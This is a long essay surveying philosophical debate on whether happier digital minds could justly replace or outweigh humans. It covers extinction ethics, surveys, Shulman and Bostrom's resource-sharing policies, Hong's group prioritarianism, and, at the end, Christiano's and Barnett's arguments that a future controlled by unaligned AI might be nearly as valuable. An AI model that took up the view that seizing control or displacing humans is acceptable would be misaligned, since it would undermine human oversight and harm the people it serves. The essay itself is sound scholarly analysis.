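Chappell, a utilitarian, agrees that it would be perverse to care only about the total. He imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom to save one of two poison victims. Because the total will be the same either way, she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks this is a deep moral mistake and that she should be torn, because each victim matters separately and saving one doesn't make up for losing the other. His version of utilitarianism recognizes many separate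 goods (your happiness, mine, Bob's), which an agent weighs against each other.

In *Constitutive Instrumentality* (2018), Chappell quotes an objection from the philosopher Seth Lazar. Since total welfare consists of the welfare of individuals, Lazar questions how anyone could value the total for its own sake and the individuals only as a means to it. He suspects that Chappell is attacking a straw man. But Chappell had given an example of this attitude in his original paper. He doesn't care whether he gets a massage on his left foot or an equally pleasant one on his right, because he values each pleasure only as part of his overall pleasure. That attitude makes sense for such pleasures, but Chappell argues that utilitarians needn't take it towards people.

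This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians see people as containers, but it doesn't rule out replacing people. A reader of Chappell's blog post *equal vs identical value* (2009) remarked that people may be replaceable without being mere receptacles, and Chappell agreed. In *Separate people have independent value*, he describes a utilitarian who feels a different loss for each person harmed but still makes trade-offs between them. If she had to choose between humanity and a galaxy of happier minds, she would choose the galaxy, though she would feel a separate loss for each of the eight billion people.

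Chappell also suggests that death might be bad partly because it cuts short a person's plans and projects, and not only because it prevents future happiness. This suggestion does count against killing, since it would make it wrong to kill someone to replace her with a marginally happier person. But a utilitarian who accepts it has to give up pure hedonism, and a large enough gain would still justify the killing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each death is as bad as losing a million good years, and that a device yields 999 units more per year than the person it replaces. The device would then make up for the death in about a thousand years, a tiny part of the billions that Bostrom had in mind. Treating death as infinitely bad would avoid this, but then it would be wrong to build a bridge if there was any chance that a worker would die.

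### Preserving what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen held that valuable things deserve to be cherished, so we should prefer keeping one to replacing it with something more valuable. Chappell summarises this view in the blog post *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008). A museum that accepted this view would refuse to burn a painting even if the ashes would turn into a slightly better one. Similarly, someone could admit that happier machines would be more valuable than humans and still object to replacing us with them.

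The preference has limits, but it's unclear where they are. A person who would keep humanity rather than replace it with successors who had twice as much welfare might accept replacement if the successors had a trillion times as much. At the workshop Chappell describes, one participant said there must be some feature that makes it reasonable to prefer the less valuable thing, such as its existence or its history with us. If the feature is our shared history, Cohen's view is close to ordinary partiality. If it is existence, the view gives a reason to preserve any valuable thing that already exists. That would include a galaxy of hedonium once someone had built one, even if humans needed the room.

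The philosopher Johann Frick applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole, which he thinks is valuable for its own sake (has "final value"). Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups his view with Cohen's. Frick's position gives a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on how many happy lives the future contains.

But if the only thing to preserve is humanity, individual people are still replaceable. Humanity would survive if everyone now alive died and happier humans took their place, or if a few thousand people lived on in a reserve. Frick therefore needs another reason not to kill people, which most moral theories can supply. Someone who wants to preserve humanity also has to decide how much it may change. Mogensen thinks it would be natural for such a person to define humanity by its mental and physical similarity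 to people today, so that radically alien descendants wouldn't count, which a transhumanist would consider a serious drawback.

### Caring about particular people

On a person-affecting view, killing everyone is terrible for those who die, and the happiness of beings who would otherwise never have existed does not compensate for it. This view is probably the simplest way to condemn the killing, but it gives no reason to continue the human race. Torres (2025) explains in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that Narveson drew this conclusion himself and saw nothing bad about extinction if everyone freely chose not to have children. His view would give him no reason to object if people did that and left the planet to machines.

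Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argued that if extinction had no involuntary bad effects on living people, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. A person-affecting view also has trouble explaining what is wrong with the choice of Parfit's second woman, who could have had a healthier child by waiting three months.

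You could also count everyone's welfare but give more weight to those you are connected with. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary that attacks the influence of utilitarians at AI companies, recommends a theory of this kind called Eigenism. It is close to how most people treat their families. But enough strangers will still outweigh the people you are connected with, unless strangers count for nothing or their combined weight is capped. If an equally happy digital stranger counted for a millionth as much as a human, it would take eight quadrillion of them to outweigh everyone now alive. By Bostrom's 2003 estimate, a single star could support over a billion times that many.

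### Which theories favour survival

In a report for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, Mogensen asks whether it would be better for humanity to survive than to die out by some future date. He assumes the answer shouldn't depend on anyone's point of view, so partiality towards our own species can't decide it. All beings that matter morally count, including animals. Parfit had raised the question at the end of a 2011 book and could say only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

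The theories of value that Mogensen examines would also have to deal with replacement. The conditions below follow from how each theory is defined.

| Theory | Human survival is better if | Replacement is better still if |
|---|---|---|
| **Total view** | The future would hold more happiness than suffering, animals included | Successors would have a larger total |
| **Critical-level view** | Future lives would, in sum, be above the threshold | Successors would be further above it in sum |
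| **Average view** | Future lives would raise the average | Successors would raise it more |
| **Negative utilitarianism** | Humans would prevent more suffering than they cause | Successors would leave less suffering |
| **Perfectionism** (excellence and achievement count) | Humans would go on achieving great things | Successors would achieve more |
| **Conservatism** | Humanity is a valuable thing that already exists | Successors would be better by more than the theory's limit |

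Only conservatism treats survival and replacement differently in principle. The other views favour humans only as long as nothing better can replace them, although the critical-level view rules out mediocre successors. Suppose either 10 billion humans could live at welfare level 50, or a trillion machines at level 5. The machines would have ten times the total welfare, so the total view favours them. On the critical-level view with a threshold of 10, each machine counts as −5 and each human as 40, so the humans are much better. But machines at level 20 would be better than the humans on both views.

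Mogensen also considers the belief that we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. Mogensen has argued that this asymmetry doesn't support antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong, although it might seem to count against human survival because only the miserable future lives would affect whether survival is worthwhile.

Whether most of these theories favor human survival depends on facts nobody knows. Mogensen mentions critics who think our treatment of animals would make human extinction desirable, and he adds that we might treat digital minds just as badly. He writes mainly about humans and animals because digital minds could be so alien that they are hard to reason about. This focus is sensible for judging the theories, but it leaves open how much better than us any successors could be.

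### What people mean by extinction

The philosopher Torres is a longtime critic of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a key moral priority. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of humanity dying out, from Being Extinct, the state afterwards. Almost everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death, but there are three main views about Being Extinct.

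- Equivalence views say that extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct. If everyone freely chose not to have children, nothing bad would have happened.
- Further-loss views say that being extinct is also bad, because it means losing future happiness, art, science or something else of value. Henry Sidgwick, a 19th-century utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".
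- Pro-extinctionist views say that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, for example because it would end human suffering. Most pro-extinctionists still oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

Torres illustrates this with a catastrophe that kills more and more people until everyone is dead. All three camps (apart from a few extremists) agree that it gets worse with each death. When the last person dies, an equivalence theorist thinks the badness levels off, a further-loss theorist thinks it jumps, and a pro-extinctionist thinks it falls. A superintelligence might also persuade everybody to stop having children, so that our species died out over 120 years. The equivalence theorist would not object, but the further-loss theorist would still consider this a tragedy.

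People who agree that "human extinction" would be bad may also mean different things by "human". Hilary Greaves and MacAskill use it to mean *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. Torres also cites Bostrom, who uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life.

| What happens | *Homo sapiens* only | Greaves and MacAskill | Bostrom |
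|---|---|---|---|
| **AI without moral status kills everyone** | Extinct | Extinct | Not extinct |
| **AI with our moral status or more kills everyone and counts as our descendant** | Extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct |
| **Everyone stops having children and no AI is left** | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |

Two people who define "human" differently might both oppose human extinction while one works to create the machines that the other wants to stop. Under the broader definitions, Torres writes, an AI that killed all eight billion of us and took our place would have committed something more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone. Torres adds that some further-loss views count as pro-extinctionist if "human" means only our species. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* (April 2024), Torres called the hope that intelligent machines will replace us a more dangerous form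 of pro-extinctionism than that of pessimists and radical environmentalists.

Torres is, "with some qualifications", an equivalence theorist, and wants to prevent extinction because of the suffering and death it would cause, including the despair of people who know the world is ending. Torres also has some sympathy for pro-extinctionist arguments and for a further-loss view called humanism, and thinks suffering matters more than happiness. On this position, killing everyone to make room for happier machines is wrong, but it is less clear what is wrong with a peaceful replacement that everyone chooses. Torres objects to a proposal to create artificial descendants. A pure equivalence view can't explain that objection unless the project would harm somebody, though Torres's sympathy for humanism might explain it.

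Longtermists can reply that they aren't hiding anything in their definitions. Greaves and MacAskill state theirs, and it excludes machines that lack moral status. AI Frontiers reports that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes used "hx-risk" for threats to humans and "x-risk" for threats to all Earth-originating intelligent life, so at least some people there knew of the difference. By Bostrom's definition of existential risk, an AI that felt nothing and used the galaxies for nothing of value would still be an existential catastrophe, even if "humanity" hadn't gone extinct.

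Mogensen's report suggests a more substantial answer. Someone who cares mainly about the values that will govern the future needn't mind if people become very different from us, "provided that they become alien for the right reasons". Such a person could accept descendants who changed gradually through choices we would endorse, but oppose a species that seized control at our expense. Mogensen has little confidence that a species that did so would have good values.

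This answers the charge that longtermists don't care how we are replaced, but it only partly answers Torres's complaint, because someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to continue will also object to a gentle replacement. And a total utilitarian who knew the conquerors would be happier than us would have to side with them.

### What surveys have found

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They then used a thought experiment of Parfit's to test how people compare extinction with a disaster that humanity survives. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or between the last two.

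With eight billion people, the first step adds 6.4 billion deaths and the second only 1.6 billion. Someone who thinks the second step is worse must care about more than the number of deaths. The table shows the percentage who thought the second step was worse in each version of the question.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No extra information** | 23% | 19% | 37% |
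| **Zebras instead of humans** | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| **Sterilisation instead of death** | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| **Reminder of the long-term future** | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| **Survivors eventually reach a utopia** | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The samples were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 students, spread across the versions. Without extra information, most people answered like equivalence theorists. When they learned that survivors would have a very long and much happier future, most answered like further-loss theorists.

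This result doesn't show that the public accepts the total view. Participants given the utopia version were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so they may have wanted to protect those or humanity itself. In the earlier American sample, Schubert and colleagues asked directly whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), with a midpoint of 4.

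Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked what people would think of extinction within the next 100 years. In two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, 69% and 66% called it bad and about 7% called it good. Among 143 Chinese participants, 70% called it bad and 9% good. The rest said it was neither. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Participants thought extinction would be worse if it were painful, but on average they considered even painless extinction bad.

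None of these questions described a world where happier beings would replace us. A commentary in AI Frontiers claims that the vast majority of the public rejects the utilitarian worldview. The public may well reject replacement, but these surveys don't test that. The commentary also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, who guesses that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept our extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than us. He thinks another one in twenty would accept it because they expect AI to be fitter to survive.

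Some utilitarians wouldn't change their minds whatever a survey found. Tännsjö thinks a surgeon ought to kill one healthy patient to save five others if there are no bad side effects, and attributes our resistance to an evolved reluctance to use physical force. In an appendix he cut from the published paper, Knutsson considers a different doubt, that people can't grasp the huge numbers or extreme happiness in the replacement cases. He suggests describing smaller populations with ordinary human levels of welfare. A survey could do this by asking whether it would be right to kill a thousand people painlessly if two thousand equally happy people would take their place.

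## 2020–2024: dividing resources with digital minds

If happier digital minds already existed and needed the energy humans live on, a total utilitarian would give it to whoever could get the most welfare from it, and humans would starve even if no one killed them directly. Shulman and Bostrom looked for a better arrangement in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, drafted in 2020 and published as a book chapter in 2021.

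Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and a super-patient as a being with superhuman moral status. If a human and a super-patient have equally bad headaches and there is only one painkiller, the super-patient has the stronger claim to it, even though the pill would relieve the same amount of pain for either of them. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks super-patients are possible because the mental capacities that give humans their moral status come in degrees. Others hold that humans have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. Shulman and Bostrom avoid this dispute by focusing on super-beneficiaries.

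### Nine possible advantages

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could have stronger claims to resources than ours. One is reproduction, since software can copy itself as fast as hardware becomes available. Factories will keep making hardware as long as the minds on it earn enough to pay for it. Competition among so many workers could push wages down to the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a human needs to eat. Companies might also delete each mind as soon as a better edition comes out. A mind that could have lived for centuries but is deleted after a week loses a great deal, so it may have a strong claim to resources that would extend its life.

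Digital minds may also be cheaper to keep, because virtual houses cost less than real ones and software doesn't get sick. In one example from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, the energy that supports a human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. David Mathers, who examined the paper for the research group Arb, found little evidence for this. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2022), he called it a common assumption in speculation about the future and suggested that someone check it.

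Running digital minds faster matters even to someone who cares only about those who already exist, because an existing digital mind can use extra hardware to fit more years of experience into each calendar year.

Digital minds might also feel pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. Mathers doubted this because it is hard to say what makes one mind's pleasure more intense than another's. He suspected that peak pleasure is equally intense in every mind capable of pleasure. A commenter pointed out that one person's worst pain might be 20 times as intense as their best pleasure, while another person's is 40 times as intense. No common scale could then match both people's best, worst and zero points. Mathers conceded that this probably refuted the simple version of his idea.

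If welfare consists of satisfied preferences, minds whose preferences take few resources to satisfy would also have an advantage. The idea of a mind with superhumanly strong preferences is harder to make sense of. An agent's choices show how much it wants one thing compared with another, but multiplying all its values by a thousand would leave every choice the same. Giving everyone's preferences equal influence would solve this problem, but it might give a digital thermostat as much say as a person. Weighting preferences by bargaining power would avoid that, but Shulman and Bostrom think it comes perilously close to "might makes right".

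If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, it is best to build vast numbers of tiny minds; if welfare grows faster, a few giant minds would be best. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if something special happened at that size, which would be quite a coincidence. Even then, designers could leave out much of the human brain. The visual cortex, for example, takes up a lot of tissue, yet blind people seem to be just as conscious as anyone else.

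The remaining advantages are a better balance of pleasure over pain and a greater capacity for goods such as friendship and achievement. Mathers was unsure whether these go together. A mind that never tires of one pleasure might have no reason to do anything else. That would be a problem for someone who thinks a good life needs a balance of different goods, but not for a hedonist.

### One being or many

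Mathers's main objection is that the paper doesn't clearly separate two ways digital minds could outweigh humans, by being more numerous or by using resources more efficiently. A super-beneficiary is an individual that gets more well-being from resources than a human does, but Shulman and Bostrom's list of ways to become one begins with fast reproduction, which only increases the number of digital minds.

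Suppose a trillion digital minds each need as much energy as a human and enjoy as much welfare. Together they would have 125 times as much welfare as eight billion humans, and 99% of the votes if every mind had one vote. But moving energy from a human to a digital mind would not increase total welfare, so a total utilitarian would have no reason to replace us.

Mathers allowed that the passage on reproduction might be in the wrong part of the paper. That seems about right, since most of the other items on the list concern efficiency, and the abstract mentions both mass-produced minds and individuals with superhuman claims. Fast copying can also be a kind of efficiency when the resources would otherwise go to new lives, because it takes about 20 years to raise a human adult and perhaps minutes to copy a digital one. But the distinction between copying and efficiency matters for policy, because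 restricting copying limits the number of digital minds but doesn't help if a single mind has a better claim to the Earth than everyone else put together.

### Basic income and votes

Large numbers of digital minds are a problem even for people who reject utilitarianism. Many of these people think you needn't give away everything you own, and that nobody may take it from you for the greater good. But they may also believe in equal votes, equal welfare payments and the freedom to have children. Shulman and Bostrom argue that these principles could be disastrous for humans in a society where some citizens can copy themselves.

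Suppose a government has eight billion human citizens and can afford to keep 16 billion humans alive. If it pays every citizen the same basic income, the payment falls below what a human needs once there are more than eight billion digital citizens. Mathers objected that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people consider this unjust, so a government could also pay humans more because they need more.

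He is right about the principle, but it wouldn't protect humans for long. If a digital mind needs 1/120 as much as a human, as in the earlier example of energy budgets, payments based on need could support the eight billion humans and 960 billion digital minds. If the digital population doubled every month, it would grow from eight billion to 960 billion in less than seven months.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on copying. They imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. We would probably then restrict reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to put up enough money for each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, we might make them share one vote with their duplicates. If we would accept such rules for humans, it may be fair to apply similar ones to digital minds.

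This test reflects their principle of substrate non-discrimination, which holds that if two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. A companion principle extends this to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Under these principles, an exact digital copy of your mind would have the same moral status as you, even though it runs on silicon and was made in a laboratory.

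Mathers thought the name was misleading, because the principle protects a digital mind only if it is conscious. Someone who believes that consciousness requires biological neurons can accept the principle and still deny that computers have any interests. The principle also gives little guidance about beings very unlike us, though Shulman and Bostrom warn against treating a mind worse because it has greater needs or higher status than ours.

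They also consider whether humans may favour their own group, as states favour their own citizens. They ask whether this would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and note that loyalty to one's community might not exclude digital minds, because a person may have closer ties to an AI they have worked with for years than to a human stranger on another continent.

### Whether to create them

Shulman and Bostrom separate the question of whether to create super-beneficiaries from that of what we would owe them once they existed. Many people who value good new lives would find the idea of creating them immensely attractive. But the philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that humans have a moral reason to oppose the creation of posthumans with much greater moral status, power or potential for well-being. If such beings had a dominant claim to scarce resources, humans might end up with nothing.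 We can avoid this conflict without depriving anyone if we don't create super-beneficiaries in the first place. Once they existed, we could protect ourselves only by denying them resources that would benefit them more than us.

A strict person-affecting view supports Agar's caution, since it implies that we have no duty to create new people, and that we have a duty not to create them if they would harm people alive today. Shulman and Bostrom reject the strict view because it also implies that we have no reason to protect future generations from climate change. But Mathers points out that you can reject that implication and still think it makes no difference whether a happy person is added to the world, since you might want whoever is born next century to have a decent climate without wanting more people to be born.

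Others think the reasons against creating miserable lives are stronger than the reasons for creating happy ones. They would have humans give up a lot to prevent digital suffering. On some versions of this view, we also ought to make sure the future as a whole contains more happiness than suffering. Creating super-beneficiaries could then compensate for suffering elsewhere.

Shulman and Bostrom leave open which of these views is right. They think the most plausible response to moral uncertainty is to set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if spending everything on super-beneficiaries would probably be better.

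### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources. In the table, the scores for policy C are their estimates. The other scores assume that super-beneficiaries are vastly more efficient than we are and that humans with no resources die.

| Policy | By total utilitarian standards | By ordinary human standards |
|---|---|---|
| **A: 100% to humans** | Close to 0% | 100% |
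| **B: 100% to super-beneficiaries** | 100% | 0% |
| **C: 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans** | About 99.99% | 90% or more |

If nobody knew whether A or B would win, both sides should prefer C. A total utilitarian would gamble on B only if its chance of winning was above 99.99%, and someone who cares only about humans would gamble on A only if its chance was above 90%. C also gives humans a fraction of the total ten million times as large as Bostrom's proposal to keep one galaxy in a hundred billion.

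The utilitarian score follows from simple arithmetic, but the human score depends on enormous economic growth. With 0.01% of total wealth, humans would be as rich as they are today only if the total had grown 10,000-fold. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create far more wealth than that.

The score also depends on how quickly people stop benefiting from extra wealth. Mathers complained that the paper doesn't explain this step, and guessed that it relies on people gaining little once they are very rich. The table shows how much the guess matters by comparing people's gains over today under policy C with their gains under policy A. It assumes that total wealth grows a trillionfold and the human population stays the same, so people become 100 million times richer under policy C.

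| How human welfare depends on wealth | Gain under C as a share of the gain under A |
|---|---|
| It stops rising at 1,000 times today's wealth | 100% |
| It rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase | 67% |
| It rises in proportion to wealth | about 0.01% |

In the middle case, total wealth would have to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰ for C to reach 90%. So the estimate holds only if people come close to the best life that wealth can buy them. Mathers recalled that Bostrom had doubted this in 2003, but both papers' claims on this point are tentative, so they don't contradict each other. Even at 67%, most people would presumably choose C over a serious risk of getting nothing.

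### Making the agreement last

Shulman and Bostrom think describing such a future is easier than preventing one side from overriding the other's interests once it has the power to. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect humans and will design their successors to want the same.

This raises the question of whether we may build minds to agree with us. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered a child to be obedient. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a child has a natural default that her parents could leave alone, while programmers have to give an AI some preferences. An engineered child might also have to suppress other desires, but designers might be able to give a digital mind a mild respect for humans that doesn't conflict with anything else it wants. This answers the worry that the mind would be unhappy, but it doesn't show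 that the division is fair, because a mind built to accept 0.01% for humans would presumably have accepted 50% if its makers had asked for that.

Bostrom and Shulman were more cautious about consent in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). They wrote that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass, and that nobody should build a mind that will probably suffer, even one that would be glad to exist.

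They also argued that human security requires an extraordinarily stable peace. As an invented example, suppose a society has a war or revolution about once every 200 years. If digital minds live a thousand times faster than we do, such upheavals might come every ten weeks, or about 400 times in an 80-year human life. If humans had a 1% chance of losing their share each time, they would have a 2% chance of keeping it for 80 years.

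One of their suggestions is "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two parties who distrust each other could build one together, but this fails if one of them can hide a flaw that the other can't find. Alternatively, the less sophisticated party could design the bot and the more sophisticated one could inspect it. In a treaty with superintelligent minds, humans would be the less sophisticated party, so they would have to design the bot. Bostrom and Shulman say many treaty bots would need at least human-level intelligence.

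### Hong's theory of group welfare

Shulman and Bostrom offer humans a share as a compromise, not because it produces the most value. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) tried to show that a world where humans keep a share could be the best one. He wanted a reason that would convince people who think that only welfare matters and that we should bring about the best outcome.

Hong assumes that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries ("supers"), each with 100 times the human's welfare. He asks whether swapping a human for ten supers always makes the world better. If it does, then starting with 100 humans and swapping them one at a time improves the world at every step, so the best world has a thousand supers and no humans.

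The total and average views support every swap. So does prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the welfare of people who are worse off. If we weight welfare by taking its square root, a human with 1 unit counts as 1, while ten supers with 100 units each count as 10 apiece, or 100 in total. Hong found that strong person-affecting views could resist the swaps, but only because they make worlds with different people impossible to compare, so they don't imply that replacing humanity would make things worse.

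Hong's suggested solution is to give priority to worse-off groups instead of individuals, so that welfare is worth more when it goes to a group that has less of it. In his example, a shopping mall would give 1,000 people one unit of welfare each per year but destroy the habitat of 100 polar bears with five units each. The mall would create twice as much welfare as it destroyed, yet it may seem wrong to eliminate the bears for it.

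If W_s is the total welfare of the supers and W_h that of humans, the overall goodness of the world is

O = g(W_s) + g(W_h),

where g rises more and more slowly as a group's welfare increases. Let g be the square root, and suppose there are 100 units of resources, each of which yields 1 unit of welfare for humans or 1,000 for supers.

| Division of resources | Total welfare | Overall goodness |
|---|---|---|
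| **All to humans** | 100 | 10.00 |
| **Half to each** | 50,050 | 230.68 |
| **99.9% to supers, 0.1% to humans** | 99,900.1 | 316.39 |
| **All to supers** | 100,000 | 316.23 |

The best division gives humans about 0.1% of resources, assuming supers are 1,000 times as efficient as humans. If supers were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get about 0.01%, which Hong notes is Shulman and Bostrom's figure.

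But in this example, the theory gives only a weak reason against human extinction. Giving everything to the supers is 0.05% worse than the best division, and would be just as good if getting rid of humans made the supers 0.1% more efficient. Hong could avoid this by making g a logarithm. The best division is then 50/50 however efficient the supers are, which gives up nearly half the possible welfare. The logarithm also falls without limit as a group's welfare approaches zero, so no gain to the supers could make up for leaving humans with nothing. Hong doesn't say which function is correct, so his theory can support anything from a token objection to human extinction to an absolute ban on it.

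The result also depends on what counts as a group. With the logarithm, dividing humans into two groups would raise their share from half to two thirds. Hong proposes, as a rule of thumb, that groups matter if belonging to them helps explain large differences in welfare, but he admits he has no full theory. He would rule out artificial groups by asking whether it seems right to redistribute resources to them. This test is reasonable for judging examples, but it makes the theory less useful for persuading someone who doesn't already think humans deserve a share as a group.

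Hong also has to avoid the conclusion that creating new groups improves the world. If society slightly oppressed its bald members until they counted as a separate group, the square roots of the two groups' welfare would add up to more than the square root of society's total welfare. He therefore holds that worlds with different groups can't be compared. On his theory, oppressing bald people wouldn't make the world better, but it wouldn't make it worse either, which he admits is unsavoury.

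It also limits what he can say about AI. Once supers exist, a world where humans die out is worse than one where they keep a share of resources. But a world where nobody ever builds supers can't be compared with either. The theory therefore gives us no reason to create supers or to refrain from creating them, even if we expect them to replace us.

Another drawback is that a small, well-off group can take priority over a huge, miserable one. If there are enough people whose lives are barely worth living, their total welfare exceeds that of a few royals. Adding one mediocre royal life may then do more good than doubling the welfare of all the poor. Hong considers adding up each group's welfare differently, but he would also accept the result. He argues that a rule that always favoured the happiest groups would give everything to supers, while one that always favoured the least happy might give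 everything to insects.

### How large a share, and for whom

Bostrom and Shulman repeated the three policies in their 2023 list and suggested minimum shares for humans, with less confidence in the larger ones. They wrote that everyone should have a fantastically good life and at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and that present-day humanity might control a significant fraction of the total, for example 10%. If 2 × 10²¹ stars are within reach, a quadrillionth is two million stars per person. Eight billion such shares add up to only 0.0008% of the total, so a utilitarian would lose very little by agreeing to them. With a 10% share, she would lose a thousand times as much as under policy C. They added that someone with a total view doesn't care where or when good things happen, so that view could have most of its influence in distant galaxies in the far future.

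They put these ideas forward very tentatively. A reply, apparently by one of them, in the LessWrong discussion of the essay *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* calls the list "the wreckage of an abandoned book project". The essay had called the list "too conservative, too anthropomorphic", and compared it to an attempt to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing how much had changed.

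That criticism applies especially to giving each person a share. *Strange Intelligence* (2026) describes "fission-fusion monsters", beings that can divide and merge at will, which it argues are a problem for ethical systems based on individual rights. If every individual gets two million stars, such a being could split into a thousand, collect a thousand shares and merge again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns of the same problem in politics, where "one AI instance, one vote" would give the most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Requiring copies to share a vote would help only if officials could tell which minds were copies and how many there were.

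Economic rights might make it possible to divide resources without counting minds. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) reports a proposal by Salib and Goldstein to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, as corporations can. Digital minds would get what they earned or traded for, regardless of how much they enjoyed it, and humans would keep what they owned. But humans who live on wages would still compete with digital workers who cost far less to support.

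*Artificial Persons* (2026) bases moral status on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of a person, someone with a sense of justice and a conception of what is good. On this view, an AI could be a person even if it felt nothing. If all persons have equal claims, a mind that enjoys resources a thousand times as much as we do gets no larger share for that reason. But an AI that feels nothing could also claim a share, which a hedonist would regard as wasted.

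Researchers in the field don't expect individual super-beneficiaries to matter much at first. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise and asked them to assume that someone creates a conscious AI by 2040. Participants estimated how much of all digital welfare would belong, ten years after that, to minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5%, the average was 23.1%, and the most common was zero. Some participants saw no commercial reason to build such minds, and others doubted that the comparison with humans made sense. But the median participant expected all digital minds together to have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first.

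These experts therefore expected the pressure on resources to come mostly from the number of digital minds, the kind of outweighing that Mathers wanted to keep separate. Their answers don't rule out super-beneficiaries in Shulman and Bostrom's sense, because a mind with an ordinary capacity for welfare could still need only a hundredth of the resources a human does. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably included too many people who take digital minds seriously. Participants also expected the public to underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare and to offer only limited support for giving them full civil rights within the first decade, in which case digital minds, rather than humans, would get too little at first.

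## 2018–2026: whether a future run by unaligned AI could be as good

Shulman and Bostrom's policies for sharing the universe assume that humans still have some say in how it is divided. If unaligned AI takes control first, humans may have no say. But the AI might have welfare of its own, and then a total utilitarian has to ask how much worse its future would be than the one humans would have made.

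### Which machines would make good successors

In his 2018 essay "When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An unaligned AI might still use the universe well. Christiano judged such an AI by asking whether it would be better to hand it the universe or to accept a 10% risk of extinction for a 90% chance of an aligned AI. Someone who maximises expected value should choose the unaligned AI only if its future would be worth more than 90% as much as an aligned AI's.

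One reader objected that an AI good enough to beat the gamble would already be friendly, so only aligned AIs are valuable. This is partly a dispute about what "aligned" means. In Christiano's narrow sense, an AI that happens to want good things, and would pursue them regardless of what we asked for, is not aligned.

Christiano thought many people are too quick to be happy for our "AI descendants" whatever they do. These people compare AIs to children, but he thought it just as accurate to compare them to corporations and imagine an "automated PepsiCo spreading throughout the universe".

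It also matters how many minds the successors create. A commenter on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* pointed out that if a single AI took over and pursued something irrelevant, almost all the universe's resources would go to waste even if that AI was conscious. One contented mind would add far less to total wellbeing than a civilisation of conscious AIs could.

### Barnett's case for near-indifference

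Matthew Barnett expected unaligned AIs to build a civilisation. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that total utilitarians have much weaker reasons to prefer human control than they suppose. Alignment gives AIs human preferences, but a total utilitarian wants minds to be happy, or to get what they want, and doesn't care whose preferences they have. Unaligned AIs will also try to get what they want, so she needs some further reason to think the aligned future would contain more welfare.

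One could argue that unaligned AIs are less likely to be conscious, but Barnett doubted this. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago, so consciousness is probably not a rare accident. Most theories explain consciousness by kinds of information processing that a sophisticated AI might share, aligned or not. Strange goals needn't prevent welfare either, since an AI might take as much pleasure in a paperclip as a person does in a luxury watch.

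She might also say that aligned AIs would inherit the human wish to create happy beings. Barnett replied that few humans wish for this, apart from wanting children, and that people mostly breed other conscious creatures to use them, for example as food. He argued that most people would rather keep a habitat natural than build data centres full of happy minds on it, and he expected humans with obedient AIs to spend their wealth mainly on themselves and their families. AIs trained on human writing, he added, would pick up human moral concepts, perhaps without all the intuitions that make humans poor utilitarians.

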